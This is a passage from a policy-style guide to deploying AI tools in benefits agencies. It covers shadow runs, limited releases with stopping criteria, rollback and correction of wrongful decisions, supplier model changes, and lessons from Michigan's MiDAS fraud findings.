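Suppose the tool would have flagged 100 claims, and caseworkers investigated 30 of them and found serious errors in 18. Because nobody investigated the other 70, the tool could have been right about as few as 18 of the 100 claims or as many as 88. The office cannot assume that the 60% rate among the 30 applies to the rest, since caseworkers chose those 30 because they looked suspicious.

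The office can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the other 70. It should also investigate some claims that neither the tool nor the staff flagged, or it will not know how many errors both missed. Investigators should not know which claims the tool flagged. However, claimants in these extra investigations may face questions about their bank accounts or wait longer for money, so the office should keep the sample small, pay claimants while it checks and get separate approval for the investigations.

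Some outcomes also take too long to appear. An eviction, for example, may come several months after a refusal. *AI as an intervention* suggests that a silent trial can use a related outcome that appears sooner. In this case, that could be whether the household falls behind on rent. Even then, the run can only show what happened after the caseworkers' decisions, not what would have happened if they had acted on the tool's.

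One advantage of a shadow run over live use is that its predictions cannot change the outcomes. Once staff act on a warning, they may prevent the event it predicted, which can make a good model appear wrong. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which this effect made successful models seem to deteriorate. The office should therefore keep the shadow run's results to compare with later ones.

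### What staff do when they can see the output

A shadow run cannot show how often caseworkers would be wrong when using the tool. In the worked comparison, the tool is wrong in 8.5% of cases and caseworkers working alone in 10.5%. If the tool helped caseworkers choose correctly in all 200 disputed cases, only the 90 shared errors would remain, an error rate of 4.5%. If they chose wrongly every time, the rate would be 14.5%.

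*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how staff respond to wrong suggestions. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 questions about food benefits, most of them difficult. One group worked without suggestions and answered 49% correctly on average. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers had set between 53% and 100%.

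Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 27 points higher than the group without one. But when the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, accuracy was 18 points lower than without a suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on easy questions by about two-thirds, so the chatbot misled people who would probably have answered correctly alone. Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. They also rejected good advice, scoring only 65% on hard questions even when every suggestion was right.

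Colorado's staff did not defer in this way. They sent only 22% of the tool's drafts unchanged, and reviewers preferred the edited versions. The tasks may explain the difference, since a recommended answer is easier to accept as is than a drafted question. The Colorado study also did not test whether staff would catch planted errors.

The Los Angeles test is the better guide for a tool that recommends yes or no. It may still exaggerate the problem, because the caseworkers had no real client in front of them and 37% failed an attention test. But caseworkers on the job are often tired and rushed too.

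Agreement among staff can also be misleading. Gallifant and colleagues later showed their system's output to 17 research staff. On one set of notes, staff agreement on how severe current side effects were rose from 0.22 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The accuracy of those ratings across all the notes rose only from 76% to 81%, which could be chance. The staff may have agreed more because they were all following the same suggestion.

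### Shadowing a chatbot behind human advisers

An office can run a chatbot in shadow if its advisers already answer people's questions. When someone sends a question by web chat, the adviser replies as usual. The chatbot also drafts an answer, which is saved in a log that the adviser cannot see. Specialists later compare the two answers without knowing which is which. The office can do the same with telephone calls if it may lawfully record and transcribe them.

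A shadow run works well for the first message but less well afterwards, because a person's second message depends on the adviser's first reply. If a pensioner asks about repaying her winter fuel payment, a good adviser will ask about her other income. GOV.UK Chat did not ask. A chatbot that then reads the whole conversation may answer correctly only because the adviser asked the right question. The office should score first replies separately and count each time the chatbot failed to ask for a fact it needed.

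Specialists can also act out whole conversations with the chatbot, using real cases as scripts. This tests whether it asks the right questions, but a specialist playing a claimant may explain the problem more clearly than a real claimant would.

A chatbot built by Nava, a company that works on public services, got 85% right when researchers gave it 89 of the Los Angeles questions as multiple choice. It got 76% right when it had to write its own answers. The lower figure is more relevant to a public chatbot, because users don't supply a list of possible answers.

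People may also behave differently with a machine. They may type three words instead of explaining their situation, ask about a debt they would be embarrassed to mention to a person, or use the service at midnight when no adviser is working. None of those questions would appear in a log of conversations with advisers.

The next step could be to show the chatbot's drafts to advisers, who check them before they reply. This is a live deployment because the drafts influence what people hear. Nava's chatbot went through a 14-week pilot of this kind with 61 caseworkers. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline over time. A shadow run could not have revealed this decline because nobody in one chooses whether to use the tool.

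### Moving to a limited release

The benefits office still needs its limited release on 5% of claims to find out how caseworkers and claimants respond. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends the same order for high-risk uses, with hidden output first and then a limited rollout with stopping criteria set in advance.

The office should choose the 50 weekly claims at random and keep running the tool silently on the other 950, so that the office can compare similar claims from the same weeks. If supervisors choose the 50, they may pick easy ones, which would make the tool seem to have improved the work.

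The shadow run also provides a baseline for measuring how much caseworkers defer to the tool. Caseworkers who could not see the tool's output decided correctly in 80 of the 170 cases that the tool got wrong, or 47%. The limited release covers 600 claims over 12 weeks, and at the same error rate the tool would be wrong in about 51. If caseworkers still decide about 24 of those correctly, seeing the recommendation has probably not made them less careful. If they get only 10 right, they are deferring to the tool and making mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, and the office should stop the release.

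Six hundred claims are too few to detect a small change in the overall error rate, but they should be enough to reveal heavy deference, as long as reviewers recheck every claim, not just those that people appeal.

When the supplier offers a new version, the office can do another shadow run, with the new version running silently beside the old one. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simulated test of robot software, a shadow stage exposed 40% of the faults in new versions that earlier isolated tests had missed. The figure may not apply to benefits, but the comparison would need few extra resources because the logging system and reviewers would already be in place.

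## Rollback and correcting past decisions

A fault can go undetected through launch checks, a shadow run and a limited release, so an agency needs a rollback plan before launch. Stopping the system may take minutes, but restoring the service, by returning to an earlier version of the tool or to caseworkers, may take days. Correcting the decisions the fault has already affected can take far longer. In August 2024 Michigan was still arranging compensation for people whom a state computer system had wrongly accused of fraud between 2013 and 2015.

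### Finding 480 people

Suppose a national benefits agency uses an AI tool on 4,000 decisions a week, and 2% of them wrongly refuse or cut someone's support, affecting 80 people a week. If staff find the fault after six weeks, 480 people have already lost money, and switching the tool off won't return it.

The agency does not yet know who the 480 are. If one decision in five goes against the claimant, they are among 4,800 adverse decisions. Checking all of these decisions at half an hour each takes 2,400 hours, or eight weeks for ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on it. This assumes that the agency knows which version of the tool handled each case. If it doesn't, and the tool has been in use for a year, the reviewers have to check about 41,600 adverse decisions, which would take 16 months.

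If the fault follows a clear pattern, the agency can first check the cases most likely to be wrong, but a language model's errors may have no pattern. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they catch 95% of the wrong decisions, 24 people will still have a wrong decision. The agency should therefore write to all 4,800 people and offer a second review to anyone who disagrees with the first.

The agency could instead reverse every adverse decision without checking, but in this example it would pay 4,320 people who were not entitled to the money. Blanket reversal makes more sense when most of the decisions were wrong or the method was unlawful, as with Robodebt, where Australia's government agreed to refund every debt based on income averaging.

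### A rollback plan for the agency

This plan assumes that the tool wrongly decided against 0.5% of people in the shadow run, and that the agency accepted that rate when it approved the launch.

| Part of the plan | What the agency commits to |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Stop if a weekly random sample of 200 decisions contains four or more wrongful adverse ones, if any wrong decision puts a household at risk of eviction, or if the supplier changes the model without notice |
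| Power to stop | The duty manager, the head of appeals and the head of security can each stop the tool without permission; only the senior responsible owner can restart it |
| Time allowed | One hour to remove recommendations from every screen; the same day to hold unsent decision letters; the next working day for caseworkers to take over |
| Fallback | Enough trained caseworkers, with up-to-date guidance and working access to the older system |
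| Records | For each decision, the tool's version and instructions, the claim data, the output and what the caseworker decided |
| Enforcement | From the first day, no debt recovery or penalties based on the faulty version's decisions until a person has confirmed each one |
| Review | Ten reviewers whom the fallback does not need, finishing within eight weeks and starting with people at risk of eviction |
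| Notices | A letter and a text message within ten working days, and a telephone call to anyone who may lose their home |
| Repayment | Within five working days of each correction, without an application, including late fees that the error caused |

At the accepted error rate, reviewers would expect to find one wrongful adverse decision in each weekly sample of 200. About once a year, they would find four or more by chance, which would set off the trigger. If the error rate rose to 2%, the trigger would have a 57% chance of going off in any one week and a 92% chance of going off within three weeks. By then, the fault would have affected 240 people instead of 480. With a sample of 400 and a trigger of six, the chance of catching the fault in the first week would be about 81%.

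Under CDDO's reference model, a service should pause if a drift alert, which warns that performance has changed, lasts more than one monitoring cycle without action. This trigger is vaguer because the model does not define how long a cycle is. If a cycle were a month, the fault would affect at least 320 people before the pause.

Several people can stop the tool because a mistaken stop usually slows the work by only a day or two, while each extra working day with the fault harms 16 people. Restarting is riskier, so the plan gives that power to one person. Guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) similarly lets authorised staff pause or stop AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) if risks emerge.

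CDDO also requires departments to report the most serious incidents within 24 hours to the senior official responsible for information risk, the data protection officer and the AI governance board. This rule covers only reports to officials, so the plan needs a separate deadline for telling claimants.

### What Australia's standard requires

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) separates criteria that agencies "must" meet from those they "should" meet. Under Statement 35, agencies must introduce a system in phases, for example by sending some users to the new version and the rest to the old one.

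The agency's *Statement 36* recommends having a rollback strategy, checking that a new version is stable before sending users to it, and returning to the last stable version after a failure, but an agency could skip all of this and still meet the standard. The standard requires a continuity plan for critical systems, but the advice to test that plan is in the explanatory notes, which are not mandatory. For pilots, the whole standard is only guidance, even if the pilot affects real claimants.

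*Statement 36* suggests that software should roll back automatically after critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, and that people should decide in other cases. Automatic rollback suits crashes and slow responses, which software can detect. It would not have helped the 480 people, because somebody had to recheck their claims to discover the error. Returning to the last version also fails if that version has the same fault, or if the cause is a change in rents or benefit rules. The agency then has to go back to caseworkers.

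The statement covers software, data and traffic but does not mention decisions the system has already influenced. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) says that rollback restores a configuration but cannot undo irreversible actions outside the system. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* recommends off switches and rollback to restore an agent's "last known safe state". If the agent has already passed a debt to a collection company, restoring that state does not recall the debt, so someone has to contact the company.

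The standard is stronger on records. It requires agencies to capture the information a system used to reach a decision, including when they use third-party tools. However, its version control criterion exempts third-party software products that are "subject to existing controls", and an agency that rents its model might think it is exempt. HMRC's *Deployment records* has a clearer rule for the British tax authority's own software. Teams must give each release and configuration file a version, record who deployed it and when, and protect the records from tampering. An agency that rents its model should also record the supplier's version number and save every output, because it may not be able to run that version again.

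### When the supplier changes the model

CDDO sets different checks for different kinds of update. In R3, the tier for benefits triage, a team releases a new version of its own model to 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone. Even a change to the tool's instructions needs approval from a change board and a limited release. When a team updates the documents that a tool searches, experts have to check the tool's answers again.

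If a supplier changes the model in an R3 service, the team pauses that part of the service, tests the new model and updates the public transparency record. CDDO is inconsistent about the lower tiers. Under its table, an R1 team only has to notify the service's owner, but under a "hard rule" for all tiers, the default is to pause until retesting is complete. A pause seems excessive for an internal search tool, so departments would need to decide which rule applies.

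After this change, the tool has to meet the launch criteria again because the earlier evidence came from a different model. A similar accuracy score would not be enough because, as Yorke's experiment suggested, the new model could wrongly refuse people whom the old one treated correctly.

Australia's standard recommends back-to-back testing, in which a team runs the current and updated versions on historical data. Reviewers can then concentrate on the claims where the versions disagree, although they still need to sample the rest for shared errors. The team can reject a bad update within days. An update that passes still needs a shadow run, because old claims may not resemble new ones.

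If the supplier keeps the old version available, the agency can continue using it during these tests. Once the supplier withdraws it, caseworkers must do all the work during a pause. A three-month shadow run followed by a month of review would then require four months of full manual service.

An agency can prepare for a supplier withdrawing a model version by signing a contract that requires at least four months' notice and forbids automatic updates before the withdrawal date. It can test a second supplier's model in advance and keep it running in shadow. It can also run an open model on its own computers, as Colorado's researchers did for privacy reasons. No supplier can withdraw that copy, but the agency must maintain and secure it, and the model may perform worse than a rented one. CDDO asks for an exit plan and a fallback in case a supplier fails, but does not appear to set a minimum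 notice period.

### Rehearsals and points of no return

CDDO expects a log of a rollback rehearsal during beta. A useful rehearsal tests all three tasks. On an ordinary working day, the duty manager stops the tool without warning the caseworkers. Observers time how long its recommendations stay on screen afterwards and check for letters still waiting to be sent. Caseworkers then decide that day's 800 claims by hand.

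Meanwhile, another team picks 50 past decisions and tries to establish which version of the tool produced each one. The team also sends test notices, makes a repayment to a test account and asks the debt collector to suspend a dummy case. Any step that fails goes back into the plan with an owner and a date. One day is too short to test whether staff could keep up the pace for a month, so the agency should occasionally run one regional office without the tool for a full week.

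Canada's Phoenix team never tested its contingency plan, and by the launch the government had given up many of the staff who could have run the old system. Rollback often becomes impossible through such decisions, which managers may treat as routine savings:

- **Staff leave.** The agency dismisses or reassigns the caseworkers, or keeps them but lets their skills lapse.
- **The old system closes.** A licence expires, or engineers stop updating the software when benefit rules change.
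- **The data changes.** The new system stores claims in a form the old one cannot read, or overwrites the original entries.

Each of these steps should have its own deployment gate. The agency could keep a copy of the original data and test whether it can move a week's new claims back into the old system. If it can't, closing the old system is irreversible, and the senior responsible owner should approve the closure only after the new system has handled a full year, including rent increases and seasonal peaks.

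### Michigan's review of 62,784 fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, shows how much work remains after a system is stopped. It cost $52 million, and from October 2013 to August 2015 the state used it to accuse people of fraud without a human check, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). Michigan Public (2017) reported that MiDAS also searched six years of older claims, so its errors may go back to 2007. MiDAS appears to have applied fixed rules, so it was probably not an AI system.

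Penalties could reach four times the alleged overpayment, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect them. A lawsuit alleged that MiDAS sent questions to online accounts where claimants never saw them, according to the Associated Press (2017).

In August 2015 Michigan stopped automated fraud findings and gave those decisions to staff, while keeping MiDAS in use. But it continued to enforce at least some of the earlier findings. Seventeen months later, in January 2017, a federal judge ordered the state, with its agreement, to stop collecting on those findings until staff had reviewed and confirmed each one and sent a new notice.

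*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the review's results for people who had not appealed. The numbers of reversed findings are calculated from its percentages.

| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85%, or about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44%, or about 9,900 |
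| Total | 62,784 | 70%, or about 44,100 |

Only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total, had been through an appeal. Correcting only the cases that people challenged would have missed most of the errors. The appeals system also had a backlog of more than 26,000 cases of all kinds in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, the accusation was based on a faulty calculation. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 6,872 reversals among cases that staff had handled. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged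 them over a year.

The agency owed refunds in only 13% of those reversals, partly because it had often not collected the penalty. By December 2016 the state had refunded $5.4 million to 2,571 people. By August 2017, two years after the automation stopped, it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that Democrats in the state legislature criticized the refunds for leaving out late-payment charges and court costs. They said some families had also lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

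A class action later won $20 million in compensation, but many people missed out. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the state had first seized on or after 9 March 2015, although the automated decisions had begun 17 months earlier. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people claimed, so about 5,000 (61%) did not. Those outside the settlement may still have received refunds in the earlier review.

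The judge said the people in the settlement would recover at least everything the state had seized from them. The fund had grown to nearly $21 million with interest, of which an estimated $6.6 million went to lawyers. Another $4.4 million was for the 969 people who qualified for hardship payments, for reasons such as eviction or bankruptcy. Final approval came in January 2024, but in August the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still warning people that they could lose their payment if they did not return a signed form (*Deadline is Monday to return forms in lawsuit against UIA*, 2024).

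Michigan's review found many more errors than appeals had, because staff checked cases whether or not anyone had complained. The compensation reached fewer people because people had to claim it. An agency that pays people from its own records avoids this problem, and it has less to repay if it suspends collection on the first day.

### Is it too expensive to keep two systems?

Suppose an agency must decide 4,000 claims a week, and a caseworker can decide 40 alone or 80 with the tool. The agency needs 100 caseworkers without the tool and 50 with it. Keeping the other 50 ready at £40,000 each costs £2 million a year, which is the entire saving on staff. This is a serious objection to keeping a full fallback permanently. It is weaker for the first months of full use, when hidden faults are most likely and the agency has not yet shown that the saving is real.

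After that, the agency could keep deciding a random 10% of claims by hand. This takes 55 caseworkers instead of 50 and costs an extra £200,000 a year. It keeps caseworkers in practice and lets the agency continuously compare the tool's decisions with theirs. In an emergency, the 55 could decide 2,200 claims a week. Another 20 trained people in other jobs, who practise one day a month, could raise that to 3,000.

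The backlog would still grow by 1,000 claims a week, so the agency has to decide in advance which cases to handle first. Queensland Government's *Business continuity management and ICT disaster recovery implementation fact sheet* advises agencies to plan around the services they have to deliver. For a benefits agency, that could mean making provisional payments to people at risk of eviction and processing routine changes of address later.

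A partial stop needs even fewer caseworkers. They could take over the 800 adverse decisions a week while the tool continued to recommend approvals. At the same working speeds, this would take 60 caseworkers instead of 100. A partial stop is suitable only if the fault does not also affect approvals, for example by setting payments too low. Caseworkers would also have to decide the adverse cases without seeing the tool's recommendation. In Michigan, an investigator had been involved in 22,589 of the fraud cases, and the agency still reversed 44% of those findings.
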